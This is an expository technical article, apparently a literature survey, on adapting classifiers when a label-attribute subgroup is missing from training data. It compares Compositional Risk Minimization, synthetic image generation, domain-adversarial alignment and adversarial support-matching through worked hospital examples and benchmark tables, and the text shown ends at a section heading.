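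The method did worse than both baselines in some settings where waterbirds on land or landbirds on land were very scarce in the source or the target. When 10% of the waterbirds on land are placed in the source, it has only 83 waterbirds in total for training a model with 512 inputs. When 90% are placed there, waterbirds make up under 3% of the target's land photographs, close to the zero share that the proof of Theorem 1 excludes. The corrected prediction combines several estimates, each with its own error, while unchanged transfer uses one classifier. When data are scarce, the added errors can outweigh the benefit. Ying and colleagues regard these settings as effectively missing more than one subgroup, and so outside the scope of their method. A hospital with few ill A=0 patients would be in the same position.

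The paper concludes that the method helps especially with the missing subgroup, but its published Waterbirds results give no separate score for waterbirds on water. The preprint comes closer by scoring all the photographs with water backgrounds together, but this score can still mislead. In the setting shown above, 68% of the target's water photographs show waterbirds, so a classifier that labelled all of them "waterbird" would have 68% accuracy and an F1 score of 0.81. The researchers had the labels to report the share of waterbirds on water that the classifier found, along with its false-alarm rate for landbirds on water, and these two figures would have shown whether the conclusion was right.

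Both experiments also satisfy conditional invariance by design. The simulated source and target draw from the same clusters, and the two sets of bird photographs are random portions of the same collection. Neither experiment includes anything like a new scanner at the second hospital, so the results do not show how much worse the corrected predictions get when the assumption is only roughly true.

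## Can the missing subgroup be inferred from the other three combinations?

The method of Ying and colleagues needs unlabelled records from the target population. A hospital that builds a model for other hospitals may have only the three source subgroups. Mahajan and colleagues developed Compositional Risk Minimization (CRM) for this situation. CRM still assumes conditional invariance, but it replaces the target records with an assumption about how the label and the attribute combine to produce the features. The analyst also has to supply or guess the target's subgroup shares.

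### How three subgroups can determine the fourth

Write p₁₀(x) for how common features x are among ill A=0 people, and p₀₀(x), p₀₁(x) and p₁₁(x) for the other subgroups, with the label first in the subscript. Mahajan and colleagues assume that the logarithm of each one is a sum of separate terms for the label *y* and the attribute *a*:

log p(x | y, a) = −E₁(x, y) − E₂(x, a) − log Z(y, a).

The energy E₁ is low when the features fit the label, and the energy E₂ is low when they fit the demographic group. Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The energies can be almost any functions of the features, but E₁ cannot depend on the group and E₂ cannot depend on the label.

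The source's ill A=0 people reveal the energy for illness, and its healthy A=1 people reveal the energy for group A=1. Adding the two logarithms also brings in the energies for health and for group A=0, which subtracting the logarithm for healthy A=0 people removes. The missing subgroup's distribution is therefore

p₁₁(x) = p₁₀(x) × p₀₁(x) ÷ [K × p₀₀(x)],

where K is whatever number makes the total 1.

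Dividing both sides by p₀₁(x) shows that the ratio of ill to healthy people with given features must be the same in both groups, up to the constant factor K. If a shadow on the scan makes the odds of illness ten times higher in group A=0, it must do the same in group A=1. The right classifier for group A=1 is then the one for group A=0 with all its odds multiplied by one number.

The hospital example breaks this assumption. The shadow appears in 80% of ill A=0 patients and in 10% of healthy patients of either group, so the formula gives 80% × 10% ÷ 10% = 80% for ill A=1 patients, but the true figure is 40%. Even with the correct target shares, CRM would give an A=1 patient a 77% probability of illness with a shadow and 9% without one, compared with the true values of 63% and 22%. The method of Ying and colleagues also gave wrong values with this single feature, 53% and 0%.

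### Which combinations the formula can reach

Mahajan and colleagues state the general rule by writing each combination as a row of zeros and ones. Here are the rows for the Waterbirds dataset when waterbirds on land are missing.

| Combination | Weight | Waterbird | Landbird | Water | Land |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | +1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Landbird on water | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
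| Waterbird on water | +1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total: waterbird on land | | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The *discrete affine hull* of the training combinations is the set of all combinations that can be written as weighted sums of them, using positive or negative weights that add up to 1. If the energies are additive, a model that fits the training combinations exactly also has the right distribution for every combination in the hull. Mahajan and colleagues prove that this guarantee does not extend beyond the hull, where a model can fit all the training data perfectly and still be wrong.

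In the merged COVID-19 data, for example, the only combinations are infected adults and uninfected children. The hull contains nothing beyond those two, so CRM could not recover infected children. Adding uninfected adults would bring infected children into the hull.

CRM works better when there are many groups. If a source had ill and healthy people from one group but only healthy people from five others, the ill members of all five would lie in the hull. Positive-unlabelled learning would need a separate anchor set for each of those five groups. In simulations with two attributes, Mahajan and colleagues found that CRM trained on a fifth of all combinations came within 10% of its accuracy when trained on all of them.

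### Training and adjusting the classifier

Like the method of Ying and colleagues, CRM uses a classifier to avoid estimating how common a whole image is. In the first step, a network learns to predict the label and the attribute together. With two labels and two groups, it outputs four numbers, one energy for each label and one for each group. The score for a combination is the logarithm of its share of the training data, minus its two energies and an offset B. The offset takes the place of log Z, and the network learns it along with the energies.

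Training cannot set the offset for the missing combination, because no example belongs to it. The second step therefore calculates new offsets for all four combinations:

B*(y, a) = log of the average, over training examples, of e^(−E₁(x, y) − E₂(x, a)) ÷ D(x).

D(x) is the sum of e^score over the three training combinations, so it is proportional to how common the features x are in the source. Dividing by D(x) cancels the effect of the source's make-up, so the average is proportional to Z. Mahajan and colleagues call B* the *extrapolated bias*.

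To classify a new person, the analyst replaces the training shares with the target shares, converts the four scores into probabilities and adds the two for Y=1. The person's attribute does not need to be recorded.

The target shares cannot be determined from the source data. Mahajan and colleagues suggest giving every combination an equal share if nothing better is known. This would be a poor guess at the second hospital, because it implies that half of all patients are ill when only 20% are. Even with the correct feature distributions, equal shares would give a patient with a shadow an 86% probability of illness instead of 56%.

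An analyst who does have unlabelled target records could estimate the shares by distribution matching, even for group A=1, because CRM's formula supplies a substitute for the missing ill people. But the accuracy of the estimate depends on the accuracy of the substitute. In the target data, 19% of A=1 patients have a shadow. If 10% of healthy patients and an inferred 80% of ill patients have one, matching that 19% requires an illness rate of 13%, less than half the true 30%.

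### The group-dropping benchmark

Mahajan and colleagues started from collections that contain every combination. They removed one combination from the training and validation data, left the test data unchanged, and repeated this for each combination in turn. The collections were:

- Waterbirds
- CelebA, photographs of celebrities labelled by hair colour, with gender as the attribute
- MetaShift, cats and dogs indoors or outdoors
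- MultiNLI, pairs of sentences labelled by whether one contradicts the other, follows from it or does neither, with negation words as the attribute
- CivilComments, online comments labelled as toxic or not, with the demographic identity as the attribute
- NICO++, 60 kinds of object with six spurious attributes, whose training data already lacked 23 of the 360 combinations

They compared CRM with ordinary training (ERM) and with methods designed for small subgroups. The best known of these is group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), which *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) defines as choosing the model whose highest average loss in any annotated group is as low as possible. A subgroup without examples has no loss to measure, so Group DRO cannot protect it directly. The paper also proves a related result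 for groups that are in the training data but lack annotations. There is always at least one group such that, if it is left out, either ordinary training already solves the incomplete problem or some solution to that problem does worse on the omitted group than ordinary training does.

Another competitor, logit correction, shifts the classifier's scores according to how often each pair of label and attribute occurs in training.

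The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. The first number in each cell is the average over all the ways of dropping a combination, and the second is the score with nothing dropped.

| | ERM | Group DRO | Logit correction | CRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 43.0 / 62.3 | 42.3 / 87.3 | 75.5 / 88.7 | 78.7 / 86.0 |
| CelebA | 39.0 / 52.0 | 67.8 / 91.0 | 57.4 / 90.0 | 81.8 / 89.0 |
| MetaShift | 60.5 / 63.0 | 63.8 / 80.7 | 68.2 / 80.0 | 73.4 / 74.7 |
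| MultiNLI | 7.5 / 68.0 | 34.3 / 57.0 | 54.3 / 74.3 | 58.7 / 74.7 |
| CivilComments | 55.9 / 61.0 | 61.6 / 64.7 | 65.7 / 67.3 | 67.9 / 70.0 |
| NICO++ | 35.3 / 35.3 | 36.7 / 33.7 | 35.3 / 35.3 | 40.3 / 39.0 |

When every combination is present, CRM has no clear advantage, and it is slightly behind Group DRO on Waterbirds and CelebA. CRM does better when a combination is missing, losing about 7 points on each of these datasets, while Group DRO loses 45 on Waterbirds and 23 on CelebA. CRM's margin over the best competitor is large on CelebA but small on Waterbirds, where another score-shifting method reached 77.3%. The NICO++ result is weak evidence because CRM's standard error there is 4.3 points.

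The difference is clearer for waterbirds on water, the combination that Ying and colleagues removed. Without it, worst-group accuracy was 38.7% for ERM, 31.0% for Group DRO, 69.0% for logit correction and 75.0% for CRM. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among the four subgroups, so CRM's accuracy on the missing subgroup was at least 75.0%.

### Results for each dropped group on CelebA

Of the six datasets, CelebA is the closest to the hospital problem because it has two labels and a demographic attribute. The appendix to *Compositional Risk Minimization* gives worst-group accuracy for each dropped combination.

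| Dropped from training | ERM | Group DRO | Logit correction | CRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women without blond hair | 37.7 | 75.0 | 82.3 | 81.0 |
| Men without blond hair | 86.7 | 72.7 | 71.0 | 85.0 |
| Blond women | 4.0 | 71.7 | 21.0 | 73.3 |
| Blond men | 27.7 | 51.7 | 55.3 | 88.0 |

The result for blond men is the strongest evidence for CRM, which classified at least 88% of them correctly though its training data contained none. Average accuracy would have favored the wrong model, ERM, which got 96.0% of all test images right with blond men missing from training, compared with 91.3% for CRM. Blond men are so rare in the test data that misclassifying them barely lowers the average.

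Ordinary training did slightly better than CRM when men without blond hair were missing, perhaps because too few men remained in the training data to create a strong shortcut. CRM's lead grew when Mahajan and colleagues added glasses, hats and earrings as attributes. On the resulting 32 combinations, CRM's worst-group accuracy was 63.2%, compared with 34.3% for logit correction, the next best method.

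### What the offset and the assumed shares contribute

Mahajan and colleagues reran CRM with the learned offsets in place of the extrapolated ones. Worst-group accuracy fell from 78.7% to 55.7% on Waterbirds and from 81.8% to 58.9% on CelebA. Across the six datasets the drop ranged from 9 to 28 points, so changing the assumed shares is not enough without also extrapolating the offsets.

Replacing the equal shares with the true shares from the test data raised CRM's average accuracy on CelebA from 91.1% to 94.3%, but lowered its worst-group accuracy from 81.8% to 34.1%. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy fell only from 78.7% to 75.2%. CRM's high worst-group accuracy on CelebA therefore depends on treating rare combinations as if they were common. This is sensible if the goal is for no subgroup to do badly. But a hospital that wants to tell patients their actual probability of illness needs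 the true shares, and the classifier can then still misclassify most of a rare subgroup at the 50% threshold.

### Two Gaussian tests of the assumption

For bell-shaped clusters with equal variance, the formula for p₁₁ gives the missing cluster's centre as the centre for ill A=0, plus the centre for healthy A=1, minus the centre for healthy A=0.

Mahajan and colleagues illustrate CRM with four such clusters at the corners of a square, at (1, 1), (−1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, −1), with the last missing from training. The other three centres give its position exactly: (−1, 1) + (1, −1) − (1, 1) = (−1, −1). The same calculation works in the earlier example, where illness and group membership shift the features in perpendicular directions. In the case where unchanged transfer gave a 2% probability at the missing centre, CRM with equal shares would give the correct 62%.

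The four-cluster design of Ying and colleagues fails the test. Its source centres are (0, 1, 0, 0) for ill A=0, (0, 0, 1, 0) for healthy A=1 and (1, 0, 0, 0) for healthy A=0, so the formula places the missing subgroup at (−1, 1, 1, 0). The true centre is (0, 0, 0, 1), two standard deviations away. At the true centre, CRM would give a 41% probability of illness instead of 65%, and it would flag about 38% of the missing subgroup as ill instead of 70%. CRM does better than unchanged transfer on both measures but worse than the label-shift correction.

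The source contains no information about the link between the fourth feature and illness, so no method could do better from the source alone. Ying and colleagues can recover that link because some of the target's unlabelled A=1 people have unusually high values of that feature.

The formula can also fail when the variances are unequal. Suppose a test result has variance 1 in healthy A=0 people, 2 in ill A=0 people and 2.5 in healthy A=1 people. The formula then gives a curve that rises without limit at extreme results, so it does not describe any population. The average in CRM's second step would still be finite because it uses a finite set of records, so the analyst might not notice the problem.

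### When a disease looks different in different groups

A rash may turn light skin red but appear on dark skin as a purple or brown patch. If the source had no photographs of rashes on dark skin, CRM would infer that they look like dark skin with added redness. A classifier built on that inference would rely on redness and might ignore a purple patch, and the source would contain no photographs that could correct the error.

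How serious this is depends on the features. A network might represent inflammation the same way on light and dark skin even though the colours differ, in which case additive energies could be a fair approximation. The assumption requires an image to satisfy two separate conditions, such as "shows a landbird" and "has a water background". Mahajan and colleagues stress that it does not require pixels to add up. But Uselis and colleagues found that the features of current pretrained networks are only partly additive, even for everyday properties such as colour and shape.

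CRM's benchmark results come from cases that suit the assumption. Waterbirds consists of cut-out birds pasted onto separate backgrounds, so the background does not change the bird. Blond hair also looks much the same on men and women. None of the six datasets is medical, so the results do not show how well CRM would work for a disease whose signs vary between groups.

Later work applies similar arithmetic to features from networks that link images with text. In *Shift by Analogy for Compositional Zero-Shot Learning*, Liu, Li and Niu (2026) recognise unseen pairs of attribute and object by measuring how an attribute changes one object and applying that change to another. Their method beat strong competitors on three standard benchmarks. It shares CRM's weakness when an attribute affects two objects differently, although a learned refinement step can correct part of the error. It also starts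 from a written description of each unseen pair, which the hospital's records alone would not supply.

### Filling the gap with generated images

Some researchers create artificial examples of the missing subgroup and train an ordinary classifier on them. They mostly use diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image that fits a description.

Basu, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification*, tested this on training sets in which 99.9% of images came from the common combinations, so the others were extremely scarce but not absent. To get blond men, they fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion on photographs of blond women and then prompted it to generate men. They generated 5,000 images for each combination, kept those that best matched the description, trained a classifier on a balanced set of them, and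 then retrained its last layer on the real photographs. Their third dataset, UTKFace, consists of faces labelled by gender, with age as the attribute.

| Worst-group accuracy (%) | ERM | Group DRO | Generator as supplied | Fine-tuned generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 29.0 | 23.5 | 69.9 | 84.2 |
| CelebA | 31.7 | 27.2 | 77.1 | 81.8 |
| UTKFace | 31.0 | 30.5 | 67.8 | 60.5 |

The fine-tuned column shows the version that did best on average, which uses a separate generator for each cluster of similar images. On UTKFace, every fine-tuned version did worse than the generator without fine-tuning. Basu and colleagues found that many of the generated images were irrelevant or unlike the real photographs.

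These gains do not show that three combinations are enough to infer a fourth. Stable Diffusion had already learned from a vast collection of captioned images, which almost certainly included blond men. A generator can supply a missing subgroup in this way only if its own training data included that subgroup, which is much less likely for a rare disease in a particular demographic group.

Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test of the generator itself in *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections*. Their chest X-ray generator, CompDiff, represents age, sex and race separately and then combines them. They withheld 16 combinations of the three, such as Asian men over 80, and compared the generated images with real X-rays of the same kinds of patient. CompDiff's images were closer to the real ones than those of two competing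 generators in all 16 cases, although its average lead over the stronger competitor was within the margin of error.

Two radiologists rated images from the withheld combinations without knowing where they came from. On a realism scale from 1 to 5, CompDiff averaged 4.17 and real X-rays 4.92. On a scale from −2 to +2 for how well the image matched the requested clinical findings, CompDiff scored 0.47, the competitors about zero and real X-rays 0.75. The match to the findings matters most for a missing subgroup, because a classifier trained on realistic X-rays with the wrong signs of disease would learn to associate those signs with the wrong diagnosis. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that poor synthetic images can bring back or even worsen the disparities they are meant to remove.

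Classifiers trained only on CompDiff's images also missed fewer diseased patients. They classified 40% of these patients' real X-rays as having no finding, compared with 44% and 46% for classifiers trained on the competitors' images. That test covered the whole patient population, so it does not isolate the benefit to people from an absent combination. The withheld combinations were also defined only by demographics, so both ill and healthy patients from those groups were absent. A generator for the first hospital could build on real images of healthy A=1 patients, but it would still have to add signs of disease learned only from images of group A=0.

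## Can a model learn features that ignore the demographic attribute?

The subtraction method and CRM keep the features unchanged and correct the probabilities. Another approach is to change the features so they carry information about the label but not about the attribute. An encoder, usually a neural network, turns each record into a list of numbers called a representation, and a classifier predicts the label from those numbers alone. If ill A=1 patients have the same kind of representation as ill A=0 patients, a classifier trained on ill A=0 patients will recognise both groups as ill.

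For this to work, people with the same label must have the same distribution of representations in both demographic groups. Under conditional invariance, the distribution for each label would then also be the same in the source and the target. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues, 2020) calls this property generalized label shift. When it holds, the ordinary label-shift correction gives the right label probabilities given the representation, even if it fails for the original features.

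An encoder that gives everyone the same numbers satisfies the condition but is useless, so the representation must also keep the information about the label. An encoder can't always do both. The shadow appears in 80% of ill A=0 patients and 40% of ill A=1 patients, so an encoder that received only the shadow would have to discard it to satisfy the condition. The approach needs features that indicate the disease equally well in both groups.

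### Hiding the attribute within the source

Adversarial training is a common way to remove an attribute. A second network learns to predict the attribute from the representation, while the encoder learns to make those predictions fail. In *Addressing Attribute Bias with Adversarial Support-Matching*, Kehrenberg, Bartlett and colleagues (2024) explain why this cannot work on the source data alone when a subgroup is missing. Every ill source patient belongs to group A=0, so a representation that reveals illness also reveals the group.

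In the hospital example, a classifier whose output is independent of the group must flag the same proportion of both groups in the source. To find all 200 ill patients among the 700 in group A=0, it has to flag at least 29% of that group. It must then flag the same share of group A=1, which is about 86 healthy people. It can avoid these false alarms only by missing ill patients in group A=0.

### Why aligning source and target can make things worse

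Adversarial training can also use the unlabelled target records. In a domain-adversarial network, the second network predicts whether a record came from the source or the target, and the encoder learns to make the two populations indistinguishable. At the same time, a classifier learns to predict the label from the encoder's representations of the source records.

The usual justification for learning features that ignore the demographic attribute is a theorem that bounds target error by the sum of three main terms: the source error, the distance between the source and target populations, and the lowest combined error a single classifier could achieve on both. Training reduces the first two terms, but *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* (Wu et al., 2019) and *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao et al., 2019) showed that training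 can increase the third.

In the four-cluster example, each source subgroup makes up a third of the source, and each target subgroup makes up a quarter of the target. We assume for simplicity that the original features separate ill people from healthy ones perfectly. A classifier that makes no mistakes on the source marks a third of it as ill. If the alignment is exact, the classifier also marks a third of the target as ill. But half of the target is ill, so at least a sixth of it gets the wrong label. Wu and colleagues prove more generally that, with exact alignment and no source error, the target error is at least the difference between the two populations' shares of positive labels.

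Under conditional invariance, every error falls on the missing subgroup. Each visible subgroup has the same representations in both populations, but it makes up a third of the source and only a quarter of the target. The missing subgroup has to make up the difference, which is one twelfth of the target for each visible subgroup. A third of its members therefore get the same representations as ill A=0 people, and two thirds get the same representations as healthy people. The classifier mislabels those two thirds as healthy, so overall accuracy is 83%.

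More generally, exact alignment with no source error correctly labels a fraction (α₁₀ − β₁₀)/β₁₁ of the missing subgroup. In the hospital example, this is (0.20 − 0.05)/0.15 = 1, so alignment would happen to work if the features were good enough. But if ill A=0 patients also made up 20% of the second hospital's patients, the fraction would be zero, and the model would classify every ill A=1 patient as healthy. Ying and colleagues call this kind of failure "collapse", because the encoder maps the missing subgroup onto a visible one.

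Zhao and colleagues derive a limit that also covers imperfect alignment and imperfect source accuracy:

source error + target error ≥ ½ × (distance between label shares − distance between representations)².

The distances are Jensen–Shannon distances, which run from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. The limit applies when the first distance is at least as large as the second. For the shares above and exact alignment, it guarantees only that the combined error is at least about 1%. It is therefore much weaker than the one-sixth limit, but it needs fewer conditions.

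Equal label shares do not guarantee success if the features also change. Zhao and colleagues give an example in which half of each population is positive. The source lies between −1 and 0, with positives in the upper half, and the target lies between 1 and 2, with positives in the lower half. Moving the source up by 1 and the target down by 1 aligns them exactly, but it places each population's positives on the other's negatives. A classifier that is perfect on the aligned source is therefore wrong about everyone in the target. Without the move, a simple rule could classify both populations perfectly.

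Their experiments show a milder version of the problem. They trained domain-adversarial networks to transfer between three collections of digit images in which the digits occur in different proportions. In all four transfers, target accuracy rose quickly in fewer than ten iterations and then gradually fell, while source accuracy kept rising. An analyst without target labels could measure only source accuracy and would miss the decline.

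### Two partial repairs

Wu and colleagues relax the alignment by limiting how much more common any representation can be in the target than in the source, rather than requiring identical distributions. With the shares above, the limit has to be at least 1.5, so that the region for ill people can grow from a third of the source to half of the target. But if the missing subgroup is placed on top of the healthy A=1 people, their region also grows from a third to a half, so any limit that permits the right answer also permits the collapse. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that alignments with poor predictions can satisfy their objective, and they add assumptions about the structure of the data to exclude them.

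Tachet des Combes and colleagues instead reweight the source examples to match the target's label shares before aligning the source and target representations. In the four-cluster example, ill people get a weight of 1.5 and healthy people 0.75, so the weighted source is half ill. It then matches the target only if ill A=1 people have the same representations as ill A=0 people, which is the right result.

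However, the weights must be estimated from the classifier's own predictions on the target. If the classifier starts by treating the whole missing subgroup as healthy, it estimates that only a quarter of the target is ill. The weights become 0.75 for ill people and 1.125 for healthy people, and exact alignment then spreads the missing subgroup over the two healthy subgroups, which reinforces the initial mistake. The method improved on ordinary alignment in tests where label shares differed, especially when they differed greatly, but a missing subgroup makes the weights much harder to estimate.

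### Adversarial support-matching

Kehrenberg and colleagues proposed a method for missing subgroups in their 2022 preprint and tested it more widely in the 2024 version. The method is designed to match the support of the two populations, meaning which combinations of label and attribute occur, regardless of how common they are. It requires unlabelled records that cover every combination, but those records need not include the attribute.

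The method compares small sets of records, called bags, which held eight images each in the CelebA experiments. If the source has no ill people with A=1, the bags would contain the following:

| | Healthy, A=0 | Healthy, A=1 | Ill, A=0 | Ill, A=1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source bag | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Target bag | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The source bag replaces a missing combination with other people who have the same label. The healthy people then cancel out between the two bags, so the bags can match only if ill A=1 people have the same distribution of representations as ill A=0 people. If the replacements came from the same demographic group instead, the source bag would contain four healthy A=1 people, and matching the bags would give ill and healthy A=1 people the same distribution of representations.

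Building the target bags is harder because the analyst does not know which combination each target record belongs to. The method sorts the target records into four clusters, using the labelled source records as a guide, and draws equally from each cluster. The analyst does not need to work out which cluster corresponds to which combination.

The encoder produces the representation and, separately, an estimate of the attribute. A decoder network reconstructs the original record from the two together. This discourages the encoder from discarding information, while the separate estimate lets it store the attribute outside the representation. A discriminator network takes a whole bag of representations and predicts whether it came from the source or the target. It gives each record in the bag a weight, and in the examples that Kehrenberg and colleagues display, the largest weights fall on members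 of the missing subgroup, whose presence distinguishes a target bag from a source bag.

Kehrenberg and colleagues prove that if the distributions match exactly within every combination, the representation contains no information about the attribute among people with the affected label. They also prove an upper limit on the error from clustering, assuming each combination forms a bell-shaped cluster in the representation. Neither result guarantees that training will reach an exact match.

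### Results on digits, faces and census records

The simplest test used handwritten twos and fours coloured purple or green, with purple fours missing from the source. Kehrenberg and colleagues ran it 30 times and reported robust accuracy, which is the accuracy on the colour on which the model did worse. Ordinary training (ERM), Group DRO and a third baseline all scored 51%, no better than chance. All three recognised the purple twos but classified virtually every purple four as a two. Support-matching scored 98.5% with clustered bags and 95% when the bags were drawn from the target without balancing.

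When the discriminator classified single images instead of whole bags, median robust accuracy fell to just above that of ordinary training. Using six or eight clusters instead of four also hurt performance. The extra clusters mostly split the missing subgroup, so drawing equally from each cluster put too many images from that subgroup in the target bags.

The CelebA test was more realistic. The label was whether the person was smiling, the attribute was gender, and each of the four combinations was missing from the source data in turn. The table shows robust accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs.

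| Missing from the source | ERM | Group DRO | Unbalanced bags | Clustered bags | Bags balanced with true groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling women | 77.1 | 84.8 | 88.3 | 84.8 | 90.7 |
| Smiling men | 78.0 | 82.8 | 86.9 | 86.3 | 90.2 |
| Non-smiling women | 73.2 | 80.8 | 85.4 | 88.2 | 90.8 |
| Non-smiling men | 68.7 | 75.4 | 80.0 | 79.8 | 89.0 |

The results in the last column depend on information that an analyst would not have. Clustered bags beat ordinary training by 8 to 15 points, but they beat unbalanced bags in only one of the four cases. Kehrenberg and colleagues attribute this to poor clustering of the missing subgroup, which was clustered with only about 60% accuracy. Unbalanced bags did well partly because even the rarest of the four combinations made up 17% of the target data. A subgroup that made up 2% of the target would appear in few unbalanced bags of eight.

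Robust accuracy also averages over both labels within a gender, so it misses some of the harm. Equal opportunity requires the true positive rate to be the same for both genders. When smiling men were missing, one gender's rate was 51% of the other's with ordinary training and 77% with clustered bags, so the gap narrowed but remained large.

The most similar competing method, GEORGE, also clusters the unlabelled target data, but then trains a classifier with Group DRO on the inferred labels. It often did well, though in three of the four CelebA cases one run in five did no better than chance.

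The evidence from tables of personal data is weaker. The 2022 preprint used the Adult Income dataset to predict who earned more than $50,000, with women above that amount missing from the source. Support-matching did best when its bags were balanced using the true groups, next best with clusters and worst without balancing. Clustering accuracy was about 70%, and results varied widely between runs for every method. The 2024 paper used Florida census records instead, with employed people who had a disability missing from the source. Support-matching had a higher median score on the paper's main measure than a competitor trained on target labels, but the reported version balanced its bags using the true groups. The result therefore does not show what a hospital or employer could achieve without knowing those groups.

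On NICO++, the lowest true positive rate in any combination rose from 44% with ordinary training to 48%. That gain is no larger than the variation between runs.

These experiments are now mainly of historical interest as benchmarks. The CelebA images were only 64 pixels wide, and the networks were small. Stronger pretrained features have since improved uncorrected classifiers, so the advantage over ordinary training might be smaller today. Newer work on missing subgroups, including CRM and the subtraction method, uses other approaches. Ying and colleagues criticize methods that align whole populations for causing collapse, which balanced bags are designed to avoid. Their experiments do not include support-matching, so they do not show which approach would do better on the same data.

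Support-matching is hard to tune in practice because the analyst has no labelled members of the missing subgroup on which to compare settings. Kehrenberg and colleagues chose their settings by checking how well the decoder reconstructed the records and how closely the source and target representations matched, but a model can score well on both and still give the wrong labels.

### When a whole group is missing

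Support-matching becomes less reliable if the source has no members of one demographic group. Suppose the source contains only green digits, while the target also has purple ones. The bags match if purple twos look like green twos and purple fours like green fours, but they also match if purple twos look like green fours and purple fours like green twos. The source labels and unlabelled target data don't rule out the second solution.

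Kehrenberg and colleagues rely on neural networks' tendency to learn simpler patterns, which usually favours shape over a mixture of shape and colour. In 30 runs on digits, median robust accuracy stayed high, but the results varied much more than before and included many extreme failures. The reconstructed images suggested that the failed runs had found the wrong solution. A hospital without labels could not tell whether its own run had failed. When only one combination is missing, the healthy A=1 people in the source rule out the swapped solution.

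### Should a model ignore the attribute?

The main objection is that the attribute may carry real information about the label. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro et al., 2024) turns this objection into a proof by dividing an image's features into those caused by the disease and those caused by the demographic attribute. Removing the demographic features has an effect only if an ordinary model would have used them, which means they help predict the label in the training data. Removing them is harmless only if they do not help in the test data. These conditions cannot both hold when the training and test data have the same distribution. This would explain why earlier comparisons on such data found no consistent benefit from removing the attribute.

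The proof is inconclusive when a subgroup is missing, because the source and target necessarily differ. But the attribute can still be informative in the target. At the second hospital, 10% of A=0 patients and 30% of A=1 patients are ill, so ignoring patients' group discards information about their risk of illness.

One reply is that the features can ignore the attribute even if the final prediction does not. Suppose an encoder found a sign of disease that appears in 80% of ill people and 10% of healthy people in both groups. Based on the overall illness rate of 20%, anyone with the sign would have a 67% probability of illness. Based on each group's own illness rate, the probability would be 47% in group A=0 and 77% in group A=1. The second hospital could estimate each group's illness rate from how often the sign appears in that group. It would not need an anchor set, because the sign's frequency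 among ill A=1 patients could be estimated from ill A=0 patients.

This answers the objection about different illness rates, but not the one about diseases that look different. Support-matching has some flexibility here that CRM lacks, because it uses unlabelled examples of the missing people, so its encoder could in principle learn that a purple patch on dark skin corresponds to a red one on light skin. But sometimes the difference itself matters. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, describe a case where patients' location affects how far their disease has progressed before they are scanned. If the encoder made the two groups of ill patients look alike, it could discard the signs that separate early disease from advanced disease.

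Jones and colleagues argue that someone who knows the field has to decide whether such differences are legitimate, since disease rates and appearance can vary between populations for known physiological reasons. Jones and Glocker add that the data alone are not enough to decide this, because opposing explanations of how a dataset arose can fit it equally well.

The benefit of ignoring the attribute also depends on how clearly the features reveal it. Jones and Glocker trained classifiers to identify demographic groups in medical images. AUC ranged from 0.64 for sex in retinal photographs to 0.99 for sex in chest X-rays. They then relabelled a quarter of the diseased people in one group as healthy and trained diagnostic models on the altered data. Accuracy fell significantly only where the group was easy to identify, with an AUC above 0.9. Elsewhere, the mislabelled group mostly benefited from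 what the model had learned about the other group. A missing subgroup is a more extreme problem than 25% wrong labels, but the same reasoning suggests that removing the attribute would help more with chest X-rays than with images that barely reveal it.

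## Who is harmed, and do fairness constraints prevent it?

A classifier transferred unchanged makes its worst errors on the missing subgroup, but those errors may harm other people instead. A model that misses every ill patient in group A=1 harms those patients, while one that misses every fraudulent insurance claim from that group benefits the fraudsters and raises other customers' premiums.

### How the gap and the decision determine the harm

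The table assumes unchanged transfer of a model that uses the attribute.

| Missing from the source | Error in the target | Y=1 means illness | Y=1 means the person would repay a loan | Y=1 means fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y=1, A=1 | Positives in A=1 look negative | Ill A=1 patients miss treatment | A=1 applicants who would repay get no loan | Fraud in A=1 goes unnoticed and its victims pay |
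| Y=0, A=1 | Negatives in A=1 look positive | Healthy A=1 patients get needless tests | A=1 applicants get loans they can't repay, and the lender loses money | Honest A=1 people face investigation |
| Y=1, A=0 | Positives in A=0 look negative | Ill A=0 patients miss treatment | A=0 applicants who would repay get no loan | Fraud in A=0 goes unnoticed and its victims pay |
| Y=0, A=0 | Negatives in A=0 look positive | Healthy A=0 patients get needless tests | A=0 applicants get loans they can't repay, and the lender loses money | Honest A=0 people face investigation |

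The harm also depends on how people use the prediction. A hospital might use an illness score to decide who gets extra care, while an insurer might use the same score to set premiums. If ill A=1 patients are missing from the source, they lose out on extra care at the hospital but pay lower premiums than their risk warrants. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift*, study a score of the first kind, which alerts staff to patients at risk of acute kidney injury. If the model makes more errors for one sex, that sex gets less access to extra care, which is the harm they want to avoid.

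Some of these errors keep the missing subgroup out of future data. A bank that refuses all A=1 applicants who would repay never sees them repay, so its next dataset lacks the same subgroup. A hospital that overlooks ill A=1 patients may record them as healthy, which is worse because later models will learn from the wrong labels.

*Fairness Theatre* (2026) concludes that neither a group's size nor its rate of positive predictions establishes which group is at a disadvantage. The paper tested fairness corrections for a system that gives early warnings about students. Two of the corrections treated the smaller group as the disadvantaged one. In the comparison between international and domestic students, the smaller group was international students, who already received positive predictions more often (92% of the time).

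### Why an audit of the source finds nothing wrong

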